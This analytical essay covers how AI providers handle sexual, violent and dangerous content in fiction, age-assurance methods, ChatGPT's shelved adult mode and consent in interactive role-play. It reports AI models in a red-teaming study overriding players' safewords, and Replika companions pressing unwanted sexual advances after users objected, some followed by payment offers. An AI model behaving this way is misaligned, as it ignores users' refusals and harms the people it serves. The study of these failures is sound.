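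### Sexual content involving minors

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all ban sexual content involving minors, whatever the user's age or settings. Anthropic's ban explicitly covers fiction and roleplay, and its *Child safety guidance for developers* applies the ban to every developer, regardless of the platform's size or purpose. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* makes developers responsible for their users' compliance with child-protection law.

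The February 2025 Model Spec made its rule on sexual content involving minors stricter than its rule on dangerous information. A model could in some cases translate or otherwise rework dangerous information that the user had supplied, since the user already had it, but it could not do the same with sexual content involving minors.

AO3 allows some written fiction that these companies forbid, if the author labels it. It distinguishes stories about crimes from content that is illegal to post, and it doesn't judge the morality of legal works. There are good arguments for that position. Nobody abuses a child to produce an invented story. Serious novels deal with the subject, including Toni Morrison's *The Bluest Eye*, and some survivors write fiction about what happened to them. A moderator who had to decide which of these works had a proper purpose would make mistakes that could silence the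 people the rule was meant to protect.

An AI provider faces additional risks. A user can generate any amount of text and ask for changes until the story matches a private fantasy, and that user may be a minor. OpenAI reports that some users have supplied real abuse material as part of a supposedly fictional roleplay, so a roleplay presented as fiction can involve a real victim. An adult could also show generated text to a child as part of grooming, which means trying to win a child's trust in order to abuse them.

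A label would prevent none of this, because it protects readers who want to avoid the content, and the user in these cases has asked for it. A child being groomed would have no control over the settings. The case for the ban shouldn't rest on a claim that purely fictional text makes its readers more likely to abuse anyone, because research hasn't established whether it makes them more or less likely to do so. The links to real victims, the possible use in grooming and the stricter laws abroad are enough to justify the ban.

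A supporter of AO3 could reply that an assistant is only a writing tool, and that an abuse survivor who uses one deserves the same freedom as a survivor with a word processor. This is a serious objection to banning the whole subject of abuse, but a much weaker objection to banning content that sexualizes children. A novelist can show that a child was abused, how adults ignored it and how it affected her later life without a sexualized scene.

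Anthropic's wording, "fetishize or sexualize", doesn't rule out such a book. OpenAI's usage policies also refer to "sexualizing children", but its 2025 post describes violations as stories that put minors in "sexually inappropriate and/or abusive situations". Taken literally, that could include a novel about a boy whose father beats him. The context makes clear that OpenAI means sexual exploitation, and it should use the narrower wording everywhere.

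OpenAI also notes that US law makes it illegal to test its models with child sexual abuse material, even simulated material, and it supports legislation to protect responsible testing. Limited testing makes it harder to find what a filter wrongly blocks or allows. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announces a new detection tool and measures that direct people to help. An offer of help is more useful than a bare refusal for a user who may be at risk of harming someone.

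### Sexual content about real people

A sexual story about a real person, whether an actor or a classmate, can humiliate or frighten her. If the writer sends it to her, it can become part of a harassment campaign. A realistic story may also lead others to believe the events happened.

The main providers' rules overlap but differ. OpenAI bans "non-consensual intimate content", a phrase broad enough to include text. It also bans using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Anthropic bans non-consensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated images, and its general ban on explicit sex also covers stories about real adults.

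AO3 permits explicit fiction about real people but limits what writers may reveal about them. For example, a writer may use someone's publicly known legal name, but may not connect a pseudonym to a legal name unless the person has done so.

AO3's approach works best for celebrities, whose fans understand that the events are invented. A label such as "fiction" can prevent confusion, and a tag lets other readers avoid the story, but neither protects the person depicted. She hasn't agreed to appear, her own filters don't affect what others read, and the label won't make the story less humiliating if her colleagues pass it around.

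An English case shows both the appeal and the limits of relying on readers to avoid such stories. Prosecutors charged Darryn Walker under the Obscene Publications Act over an online story about the rape and murder of the members of Girls Aloud, a pop group. They dropped the case in 2009, after expert evidence that people were unlikely to find the story unless they searched for that kind of material. The evidence answered the concern that young fans would come across the story by accident, but it didn't address any harm to the singers.

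The risk is greater with images. In January 2026, people used Grok to make sexualized pictures of real women and girls from ordinary photographs, which led to investigations in several countries. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it doesn't cover text. A written story is easier to recognize as invented and less likely to deceive.

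This leaves room for a narrower rule on text than on images. A clearly fictional sexual story about a famous adult does little harm if it stays private, so a total ban is harder to justify than the ban on sexualizing minors. But the provider can't control whether the user shares the story, and it can't reliably tell a little-known celebrity from an ex-girlfriend with a public profile. With a fixed limit on sexual stories about identifiable people, the provider doesn't have to make those judgments. The limit rarely hinders the novelist, since she can usually invent a character, but it rules out some satire and a long tradition of fan fiction about real people.

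### Instructions that work outside the story

Some information, such as a working method for making a weapon, is just as usable in reality when it appears in a story. OpenAI and Anthropic ban assistance with weapons development.

A warning would be particularly ineffective here because, while it would help squeamish readers skip the passage, it would also help anyone looking for instructions find them. The potential victims are outside the conversation and have no chance to consent, and an adult can't accept the risk on their behalf by changing a content setting.

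The restriction need not spoil the scene. A thriller's readers have to believe that a chemist knows what he is doing, and his nerves, damaged equipment and argument with an accomplice can convince them without a working procedure. The assistant can write all of this, leave the technical steps vague and tell the novelist that it has done so.

The severity of the possible harm should determine how cautious the assistant is. In OpenAI's first Model Spec, presented in *Introducing the Model Spec*, the model should decline to teach shoplifting but should tell a shop owner which methods to look out for. OpenAI accepts that someone could misuse the second answer and treats such misuse as the user's misconduct. A crime novelist could reasonably expect similar latitude for a shoplifting scene. Detailed instructions for making a biological weapon are different, because a single misuse could kill many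 people and punishing the user afterwards wouldn't undo the harm.

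## Age checks and ChatGPT's shelved adult mode

A provider can enforce a fixed limit without knowing anyone's age, because the limit applies to every user. But if the provider lets adults turn on explicit sex in fiction, it needs some way to tell a 41-year-old novelist from a 15-year-old who types the same request.

*Age assurance* is any method of checking whether a user is an adult. Every method lets some minors through or shuts some adults out, and most do both. OpenAI ran into this problem when it tried to add an "adult mode" to ChatGPT, a plan it announced in October 2025 and shelved five months later.

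### Asking, estimating and checking

The simplest age check is to ask users whether they are adults. AO3's "Yes, Continue" button and Storychat's tick box both work this way. Self-declaration costs almost nothing, reveals almost nothing about the user and never locks out an honest adult, but it doesn't stop a teenager who is willing to lie. AO3's button is best understood as a warning that gives young readers a chance to turn back.

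Age prediction estimates a user's age from behavior. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced such a system for ChatGPT on January 20. The system uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. When the estimate is uncertain, the system applies the teenage restrictions. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, also lists the general topics a person talks about as a signal. The system could in principle mistake a novelist for a schoolchild if she writes about schoolchildren and asks about their lessons all day.

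Age prediction is convenient because the user doesn't have to do anything, but it requires the company to analyze her habits. The company's estimate can also change, so an account may suddenly move to the teenage version after months on the adult one.

A selfie check estimates age from a face. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six such programs in 2024, and good results typically had an average error of around three years. That is accurate enough to recognize most 40-year-olds as adults but not to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old. A service can require a face that looks well over 18, but then many young adults need another way to prove their age.

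An identity document gives an exact date of birth. A minor can use an older sibling's, so the checker may compare the photo with a live selfie. Some adults have no identity document, and others won't submit one to use a writing tool.

| Method | Accuracy | What the user reveals | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Depends entirely on honesty | A claimed age | Almost none |
| Age prediction | Errors in both directions | Patterns of use | Building and running a model |
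| Selfie | Weak near the age of 18 | An image of her face | An outside service, and a minute of her time |
| Identity document | High, if the document is hers | Legal name, birth date and photo | An outside service; excludes people without documents |

OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, to handle selfies and identity documents. According to the help page, Persona deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. The arrangement is sensible, but the images could still leak before they are deleted. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor that had been using them to review appeals about age.

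An identity check would cost AO3 money and also make its users less anonymous. The archive doesn't collect real names, and people who write explicit stories under a pseudonym have good reason to keep their names private.

### From announcement to indefinite hold

On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults starting in December. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, notes that OpenAI was already facing scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on users' mental health. Altman said the company had dealt with the serious problems and could safely relax most restrictions.

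Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which had also objected to OpenAI's plans in 2024. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to R-rated films, according to Fortune (2025). The comparison fits the age limit better than the product, because an erotic chat, unlike a film, adapts to each user.

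OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of outside advisers the same day. Altman's post came hours later and surprised his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report.

OpenAI did not release adult mode in December and moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed the advisers, and all eight objected, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, another account of the Journal's report. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would almost certainly find a way to access adult mode. One adviser cited people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had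 already told the council it intended to go ahead.

On March 6, OpenAI confirmed a second delay (QOSHE, *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI*, 2026). It wanted to work on things that mattered to more users. Later that month, the Journal reported that adult mode would be narrower than many people had imagined, producing text but no erotic images, audio or video. A spokeswoman called it "smut rather than pornography". Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”* says the company still hoped to launch in about a month.

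In late March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put ChatGPT's adult mode on hold indefinitely. OpenAI said it didn't yet have enough evidence to make a decision and wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment first. It also wanted to concentrate on its main products and drop "side quests", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

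The Financial Times's sources gave further reasons for shelving the feature. Some investors saw a large risk to OpenAI's reputation and little money to be made. Some employees doubted that the feature served the company's mission, and one senior employee left over it. Engineers had trouble getting models to write erotica after earlier training had taught them to avoid it. Models trained on data with sexual content also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). GPT-4o without its safety training had also often broken the written limits it was given.

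Adult mode was still on hold in September. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, reported that the mode had no launch date and that ChatGPT still applied its existing restrictions to requests for erotica.

The objection about attachment applies much more to some uses than to others. OpenAI's spokeswoman compared adult mode to romance fiction, but the advisers were worried about a chatbot that a user might treat as a partner. The evidence on attachment that OpenAI was waiting for has little bearing on a novelist who needs an explicit scene between two invented adults, especially if the assistant narrates the scene and plays no character in it. OpenAI could have allowed such scenes and kept erotic role-play switched off. It would still have needed an age check and a model that respected exclusions, and some users would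 have tried to turn the narrator into a partner.

### What a 12% error rate means

Many reports on adult mode repeat the Wall Street Journal's March 2026 claim that OpenAI's system classified 12% of minors as adults. Engadget reports that this happened "at one point", and The Decoder says "at times". Tangermann attributes the figure to inside sources and omits the qualification. The figure is therefore leaked and undated, and the error rate may have changed since.

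The Financial Times's figure is similar but less clear. Engadget gives it as an error rate above 10%, while The Next Web gives it as about 10% and interprets this as roughly one user in ten who could be misclassified. An error rate of 12% among minors is a different measurement from one of 10% among all users. If a service had 100 million minors and 800 million adults, and misclassified 12% of the minors and 2% of the adults, its overall error rate would be about 3%.

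OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof. Neither the company's January announcement nor its help page gives an error rate, so outsiders can't check either claim against one.

The Journal put the number of ChatGPT users under 18 at around 100 million a week. If the system misses 12% of them, 12 million minors get the adult version. Not all of them would have asked for erotica, but if one in ten had, that would have been 1.2 million. It is unclear whether the 12% includes teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up, whom OpenAI puts in the teenage version without a prediction.

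OpenAI could miss fewer minors by treating more doubtful cases as minors, but this would also misclassify more adults. How many more depends on how well the system separates the two groups. In the invented example below, a service has 100 million minors and 800 million adults. The system scores each account on how young its owner seems, and the two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. When the threshold is set so that the system misses 12% of minors, it wrongly flags 5% of adults.

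| Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors | Adults' share of the teenage version |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million (12%) | 40 million (5%) | 31% |
| 5 million (5%) | 96 million (12%) | 50% |
| 1 million (1%) | 249 million (31%) | 72% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row catches 11 million more minors but restricts 209 million more adults, or 19 adults for each additional minor. In the bottom row, most people in the teenage version are adults. OpenAI's actual figures are unknown, but any system whose scores for adults and minors overlap faces the same trade-off. A better model would miss fewer minors and restrict fewer adults.

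Another solution is for OpenAI to use age prediction to choose which version of ChatGPT a person sees first, then require a selfie or document from anyone who wants to turn on erotica. A minor whom the system mistook for an adult would still have to get past the second check. If all 12 million tried and the check wrongly passed 5% of them, 600,000 would get through, half as many as in the earlier example, where only one in ten tried. Altman's phrase "verified adults" suggests something like this, but The Next Web describes OpenAI's approach as relying on prediction instead of firm identity checks.

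The strictness of the check could also depend on the theme. A wrong guess that lets a 17-year-old read a graphic battle is less serious than one that gives a 13-year-old erotica, so age prediction might be enough for violence but seems too weak for explicit sex.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI kept its age-prediction system after shelving adult mode, the feature that was supposed to benefit from it. On August 18, 2026, it launched a separate version of ChatGPT for people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that the company automatically places users there if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18. A user who claims to be 25 may therefore still be placed in the teen version.

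The help page says this version may reduce graphic violence and gore, as well as "sexual, romantic, or violent roleplay". The rules are broader for role-play than for other content because they also cover non-graphic violence and non-sexual romance. On that wording, a 16-year-old could probably ask for a story about a knight who fights in a battle, but might not be able to role-play as the knight. A romance that an AO3 author could rate "Teen and Up" might also be unavailable as a role-play.

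Much of the new version concerns how the chatbot presents itself. According to *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026), it shouldn't use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, call itself a friend or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers also get more frequent reminders to take a break, and they or their parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. OpenAI's advisers were worried about attachment, and these rules address it more directly than a list of forbidden themes would. They could interfere with fiction if the model also applies the limits on its own language to characters' dialogue, such as a line in a school play where a character says she is lonely.

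The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on October 7, rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play in the tests, but its alerts to parents failed. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI already knows that an account linked to a parent belongs to a teenager, so even a perfect age check would not have prevented these failures.

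Soon after the January rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had also ended up in the teenage version and worried about giving up privacy to get out. The report doesn't establish how many adults were affected.

In January OpenAI promised that such users would always have a fast, simple way to restore full access with a selfie, but the current process is more complicated. When the system moves an adult out of the adult version, she gets an email and a prompt, and can verify her age at any time. Persona may ask for a selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. Other users can't always verify their age, and because of a bug, the mobile apps currently show the verification button to some people who can't use it. Once someone verifies her age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on her account.

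A novelist mistakenly placed in the teenage version can keep her account and drafts, but her war chapters may come back milder than before. She can at least learn why from the email and prompt.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18, citing reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It first limited these users to two hours a day, then reduced the limit to zero by November 25.

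The company replaced open-ended chat for teenagers with a format called Stories, in which users pick characters and a genre, then make choices about the plot. This keeps interactive fiction available but makes it harder to turn a character into a constant companion. It also removes much of the writing, because teenagers choose between options instead of describing what their characters do in their own words.

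Character.AI's policy doesn't need a classifier to decide which conversations between a teenager and a character are acceptable, but it still depends on age assurance. A mistake has worse consequences than on ChatGPT, because an adult mistaken for a minor loses the main feature of the service, and a minor mistaken for an adult gets full access.

### The Supreme Court and the Texas age-check law

American courts used to be skeptical of laws that made adults prove their age online. In *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004), the Supreme Court upheld an order blocking a federal law that relied on such checks. The Court thought filtering software, which parents could install themselves, was likely to protect children while burdening adults less.

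The court took a different view in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on June 27, 2025. The case concerned a 2023 Texas law that covers commercial websites if more than a third of their material is sexual and "harmful to minors", which roughly means obscene from a child's point of view. These sites must verify that visitors are at least 18, for example with a government document, and may not keep the identifying information.

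The court upheld the law by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that states may keep such material from children and that requiring proof of age is an ordinary way of doing so. The law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, so the court applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important public interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Texas did not have to show that filters would work less well.

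Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued for strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive measure could achieve its aim. She reasoned that adults have a constitutional right to see this material, and that handing over an identity document to a pornographic site deters people in a way that showing one at a shop counter doesn't. She accepted that the Texas law might survive the stricter test. Her approach would have made it easier to argue that a good filter can replace an age check.

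The ruling permits age-check laws of this type but doesn't require anyone to check ages. The Texas law also fits a general-purpose assistant poorly, since sexual material would probably make up far less than a third of what ChatGPT writes, even with an adult mode. A product built for erotic stories would fit better, though a court might still have to decide how the law's definitions apply to text that doesn't exist until a user asks for it.

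### AO3's parent body and app-store checks

A later Texas law requires app stores to establish each user's age group and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. Developers must supply age ratings for their apps. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, and Texas appealed.

In June 2026 the Organization for Transformative Works and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed a brief in the appeal. Tushnet (2026) says in *Amicus in 5th Circuit age verification/app store case* that the brief emphasizes how much noncommercial speech the rating, age-verification and consent requirements affect. The law upheld in *Paxton* applies to sites with a large share of sexual material, but an app-store rule also covers dictionaries and news.

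Supporters can answer that one check at the store is less intrusive than separate checks by dozens of apps. The law requires stores to pass a user's age group to developers, so an AI company could choose a teenager's default settings without analyzing her habits. That is an advantage over predicting age from behavior, at least on phones, though people can also use assistants through a web browser.

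The direct effect on AO3 may be small, because it has no official app and most phones come with a browser. But the objection is still a good one, because a teenager shouldn't need a parent's permission to download an encyclopedia just because other apps contain erotica, and an adult shouldn't have to prove her age to download that encyclopedia. If a company checks age only when someone turns on an adult content setting, people who never want that setting don't have to prove their age.

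## Consent in interactive stories, and the harms recorded there

An age check can show that a user is an adult, but not what she has agreed to read. On AO3, a reader who opens a story labeled for graphic violence agrees to read a text that an author has already written. In an interactive story, the user and an AI model take turns adding to the plot, so most of the story doesn't exist yet when she accepts the label.

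### Agreeing to an unwritten story

Suppose a user plays the doctor on a merchant ship, after accepting a warning that the story may contain violence. For two weeks the only violence is a tavern brawl. Then the captain, whom her character has come to trust, attacks the doctor. The warning was accurate, but she couldn't have learned from it who would be violent or toward whom. The provider couldn't have told her either, because the plot depended partly on what she typed.

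The scene also addresses her as "you". The captain answers what she says, and if she tries to leave the cabin, the model's output determines whether the door opens. Unlike a novel's reader, she loses control of a character she is playing, which may make an unwelcome scene more upsetting. The experiments on content warnings can't confirm this because they used finished pictures, films and texts.

Even rare filtering errors can add up in a story that lasts for months. A user who reads 30 replies a day for 100 days reads 3,000. If each reply has a one-in-1,000 chance of including something she excluded, she has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In that time she may also change her mind or forget what she allowed.

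### What consent would require

The user's agreement means little unless she knows beforehand what the story may include. The product can list the themes her settings permit and describe the model's tendencies, such as turning friendships into romances, though it can't predict the plot.

A player's choices would need to be specific. If she allows violence in the story, she may still not want other characters to hurt hers, and if she allows romance, she may want to limit who can start it. A settings page could include a one-line question about each.

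She would also need an easy way to withdraw. She can close the app, but when she returns, the model continues from the passage that upset her. A better control would stop the reply, delete the passage from the model's context, and let her say what to avoid without explaining why.

The product would have to ask again, briefly and outside the story, when the story introduces a new theme, becomes much more intense or changes who is at risk. Before the captain turns on the doctor, it could ask the user whether she wants a betrayal that puts her character in danger. That spoils some of the surprise, as a death warning does on AO3, so she should be able to switch the question off for themes she chooses. She would then decide whether to be warned, a choice that AO3 leaves to the author.

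### Lines, veils and the X-card

People who play tabletop role-playing games, such as Dungeons & Dragons, have dealt with this problem for years. They make up a story aloud without knowing in advance where it will go, usually with a game master who describes the world and speaks for everyone the players meet.

One common method is "lines and veils", a term coined by the game designer Ron Edwards. According to *Table Tools*, a guide for players, a line keeps something out of the story, while a veil lets it happen offscreen. A group might draw a line at cruelty to animals and a veil over torture. In an AI product, a line would be an exclusion, and a veil would be softening that the user has asked for, such as moving a killing offstage. The Strong National Museum of Play's *Keeping the Adventure Fun for Everyone* advises groups to settle their lines and veils before they start.

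The X-card can handle content that few lists of sensitive themes would include. In *Safety Tools for Simulations and Role-Playing Games*, its creator, John Stavropoulos, explains that anyone at the table can lift or tap a card marked with an X, without giving a reason, and the group then edits out whatever made that person uncomfortable. He has seen players use it to remove a character's smoking, because one of them was trying to quit, and to remove funny elves from a realistic horror game.

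Limits that players set in advance can also be misleading. In a comedy game that Stavropoulos describes, a player ruled out non-consensual sex and then had her own character attempt it. She had meant only that it shouldn't happen to her character. A checkbox for "sexual violence" would not have recorded that distinction either.

The evidence for these tools comes from practical experience. Stavropoulos has played thousands of games and seen players use the card hundreds of times, so he is well placed to describe how it works and where it fails. But he doesn't compare games with and without it, and he can't know how many players wanted to use it and didn't. He acknowledges that some people feel too anxious to use it, and that it may encourage a group to play more intensely. The museum quotes two designers who curate a collection of such tools and say the tools depend on communication and trust.

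In a private story, there are no other players who might notice that someone has gone quiet. There is also no group to disappoint, so pressing a stop button may be easier than lifting a card in front of other players. Góngora et al. (2023), in *Skill Check*, wanted AI game masters to offer boundaries that players can see and adjust, and pointed to games in which players can signal discomfort silently.

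Providers should adopt one of Stavropoulos's rules for the X-Card, which lets players opt out of content. A player who doesn't use the card hasn't agreed to everything else, and nobody may answer her later complaint by saying that she didn't use it. A company might easily be tempted to treat an unpressed opt-out button as consent.

### Whether models obey a stop signal

In *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models playing a game's villain respect a player's wish to stop. They instructed each model to stay menacing and in character but to respect the player's safety signals, and the scenarios included an agreed safeword, "lantern". Another AI model played the part of the players and scored the replies. Each villain went through 240 conversations of up to eight turns.

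Two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and Gemma4-31B, overrode the player's signals in 58% and 62% of the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to make the opposite mistake and broke character in 73%, particularly when players stepped outside the story. The method searches for situations in which a model fails and then tries variations on them, so these aren't everyday failure rates. All three models are also much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

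Breaking character is the less harmful mistake. A human game master would also drop the villain's voice to answer a player who had stopped the game. Still, a provider shouldn't rely on the model to stop when a player asks. A button in the app can halt the text and delete the last passage without the model's involvement, but keeping the theme out of later scenes depends on the model.

### Unwanted advances from Replika

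The app Replika gives each user an AI companion that can act as a friend, mentor, sibling or romantic partner. In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews of the app written between 2017 and 2023. They set aside very short and very long reviews, kept 35,105 negative ones and used GPT-3.5 to find complaints of sexual harassment. After they removed 240 false positives by hand, 800 reviews remained.

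| What the reviewer described | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Sexual behavior that continued after the user objected | 177 |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 |
| Advances that led to a request for payment | 93 |
| Safety measures that failed | 85 |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 |

The 85 reviews about failed safety measures matter most for content settings. These users had voted down the replies, told the companion to stop, or chosen a relationship such as "friend" or "brother", but the advances continued. Replika already had a kind of setting, but the model didn't reliably follow it. Some users who had chosen a romantic partner also complained that the companion was more sexual than they wanted. Choosing "partner" specified the kind of relationship but not how explicit it should be.

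In the 93 reviews about payment, some users said they received a blurred sexual image and then an offer to subscribe. If their accounts are accurate, the company stood to profit from advances they hadn't requested, and a more detailed settings page wouldn't remove that incentive.

The researchers saw only the reviews, not the conversations. The 800 complaints make up 2.3% of the negative reviews they examined, but this gives little indication of how many users had such an experience. The timing is more informative, because complaints peaked in December 2022, at 2.97% of that month's reviews, when Replika extended erotic selfies to male avatars, and fell after the company restricted erotic role-play in early 2023. Press coverage in the same months may also have affected what people wrote.

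Reddit users have reported similar behavior. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of posts about romance with AI, grouped 665 posts (20.2%) under risky or undesired chatbot behavior. Many of these described unsolicited or exaggerated sexual advances, but others described incoherent replies or chatbots that seemed to have a will of their own, so the 20.2% isn't a rate of sexual advances. In other posts, users complained that an update had made romance impossible.

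### Too much and too little on Character.AI

On Character.AI, users write characters for others to talk to. In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 5.7 million character descriptions in 2025 and analyzed 1,468 of the most popular and 1,000 chosen at random. Of the popular ones, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, 26% involved unequal power and 22% involved violence or abuse. These figures describe what the creators intended, as the researchers didn't see what the characters went on to say.

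A study of 2,078 posts from Reddit communities found that some users complained of characters turning sexual without prompting, even in role-plays about families. Far more often, users were frustrated by too little sexual content. Filters had stopped replies midway, and one user reported that they blocked even cuddling and kissing.

"Far more often" describes these posts, not Character.AI's users in general. Kieserman and colleagues published no counts for the two complaints, and the company had tightened its filters in recent years. Reddit also attracts people who want to trade ways around the filters, whereas someone who was badly upset by a scene may have left. Even so, the posts show why one filter for everyone works poorly, since tightening it makes the more common complaint worse and loosening it exposes more people to scenes they never wanted.

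Some complaints concerned pace. One user wrote, "I want a bot that falls in love with me but not right away!" Users can't request that through a rating, because a romance would get the same rating whether it took five minutes or five weeks. A setting such as "romance only if I start it" would come closer to meeting that request.

Kieserman and colleagues suggest letting users hide characters meant for intimacy, or adding tags and warnings like those on AO3. They note that people may overlook warnings and that nobody can review the model's replies in advance. Tags would help a user choose a character, but they describe what the creator planned, and the model may depart from that within a few turns.

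### What young users asked for

*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (Blake, Carter and Velloso, 2026) examines Character.AI's official Discord community. Half of the 4,172 people who introduced themselves there gave their age as 13 to 17. The researchers analyzed 148 posts by users under 18, mostly from the winter of 2024–25, before the company closed open-ended chat to minors.

Young users often complained that characters started unwanted romances. Some said adult characters had made advances toward the underage characters they were playing, or that a character meant to be a sibling kept insisting on romance. Others said characters ignored their sexual orientation. One proposed the rule "if you want to do romance the bot asks for consent".

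Other teenagers wanted weaker filters, mainly for violence. The filters could block a dragon's attack on a village or a slapstick punch, although these teenagers had seen similar violence in the games and cartoons they liked. One wanted to describe scars and wounds, and some asked for gore.

A 14-year-old may want more sword fights and no romance. Those requests are compatible, but a single scale from strict to permissive can't give her both. If a character asks before starting a romance, she can refuse, but agreeing can't unlock sexual content for her as it can for an adult, because the providers' fixed limits rule it out.

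The posts came from keen users in channels for feedback, feature requests and stories about characters, and nobody verified their ages. The study doesn't report how many asked for consent or for looser filters, so it shows that some users wanted each but not how common either request was.

Blake and colleagues would like systems to recognize why a young person wants a scene instead of filtering by theme. That would help with dragon stories and slapstick, but it would be risky with bleak stories because, as they point out, a troubled character can be entertainment for one teenager and a way of working through real distress for another. A model that guesses wrong could interrupt harmless play or miss someone who needs help, so it is safer to ask the user a brief question outside the story.

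### When Replika removed erotic role-play

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexually inappropriate content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company then removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Companions that used to join in now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote of rejection and heartbreak, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company let people who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version.

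De Freitas and colleagues compared posts from before and after the Replika update and concluded that it had led to mourning and worse mental health. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), citing a Harvard Business School working paper, reports that the share of posts about mental health in Replika's Reddit community rose from 0.13% to 0.65%. Because the update was sudden and users did not choose it, this comparison is better evidence of cause than a survey that finds lonely people using companions. But posts about mental health remained under 1% of the total, and a few very distressed people could have written many of them.

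Together with the Play Store reviews, this history makes a good case for individual settings. After the same decision, complaints of harassment fell and people who had wanted the feature grieved. Any single rule would have failed one of these groups, while a setting that controlled the model's output could have served both. But that setting wouldn't have satisfied the Italian regulator without a reliable way to keep minors out.

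The lack of notice added to the harm. Replika could have announced the change, explained it and offered existing users a transition, at least outside Italy. De Freitas and colleagues propose that users grieved because the companion they knew seemed to be gone. The researchers expected a companion that suddenly became colder to cause similar distress, even if nothing sexual had changed.

### Dependence without explicit content

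De Freitas and colleagues also surveyed 101 people from Replika communities on Reddit, who felt closer to their companion than to their best human friend. Volunteers from such communities are probably more attached than most users. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, used an AI model to help analyze 22,374 discussions from Character.AI's main Reddit community. They describe users as both performers and directors, who play a role and shape the character they talk to. Users reported emotional outcomes including attachment and embarrassment, so knowing that you helped invent a character evidently doesn't prevent attachment to it.

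Some people describe their chatbot use as an addiction. Kieserman and colleagues gathered 830 posts on the subject, partly by searching for that word, so the sample can't show how common the problem is. "Addiction" here also isn't a diagnosis. One user had skipped classes. Another averaged almost seven hours a day and concluded that the chatbots were making their loneliness worse. A third was grateful that Character.AI had helped them move away from more harmful addictions, though it hadn't ended them.

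Hours of use alone are a poor measure of dependence. One teenager in Blake and colleagues' study, for example, had developed a plot three books long. Many of the young users switched characters as their interests changed, so a person who can't stop may depend on the activity more than on any one companion.

Lonely or troubled people may also be more likely to use companions. The update showed that losing a companion can hurt, but it did not show that having one is harmful.

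These harms do not require explicit content. Users in these studies also turned to chatbots that played parents, friends and comforting cartoon characters. Many of those conversations would correctly receive AO3's General Audiences rating, which does not indicate the risk of dependence.

### The lawsuits over two deaths

Blake and colleagues mention lawsuits that link the suicides of two minors to role-play with AI characters. In the first, from October 2024, a mother in Florida alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had led her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Blake and colleagues, citing an advocacy group's press release, say he had played a character himself in a fantasy role-play that grew to include deeply personal matters.

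In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that Character.AI and Google had to face the lawsuit. At that stage, a court assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the claims could succeed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial decided what part the chatbot had played in the boy's death.

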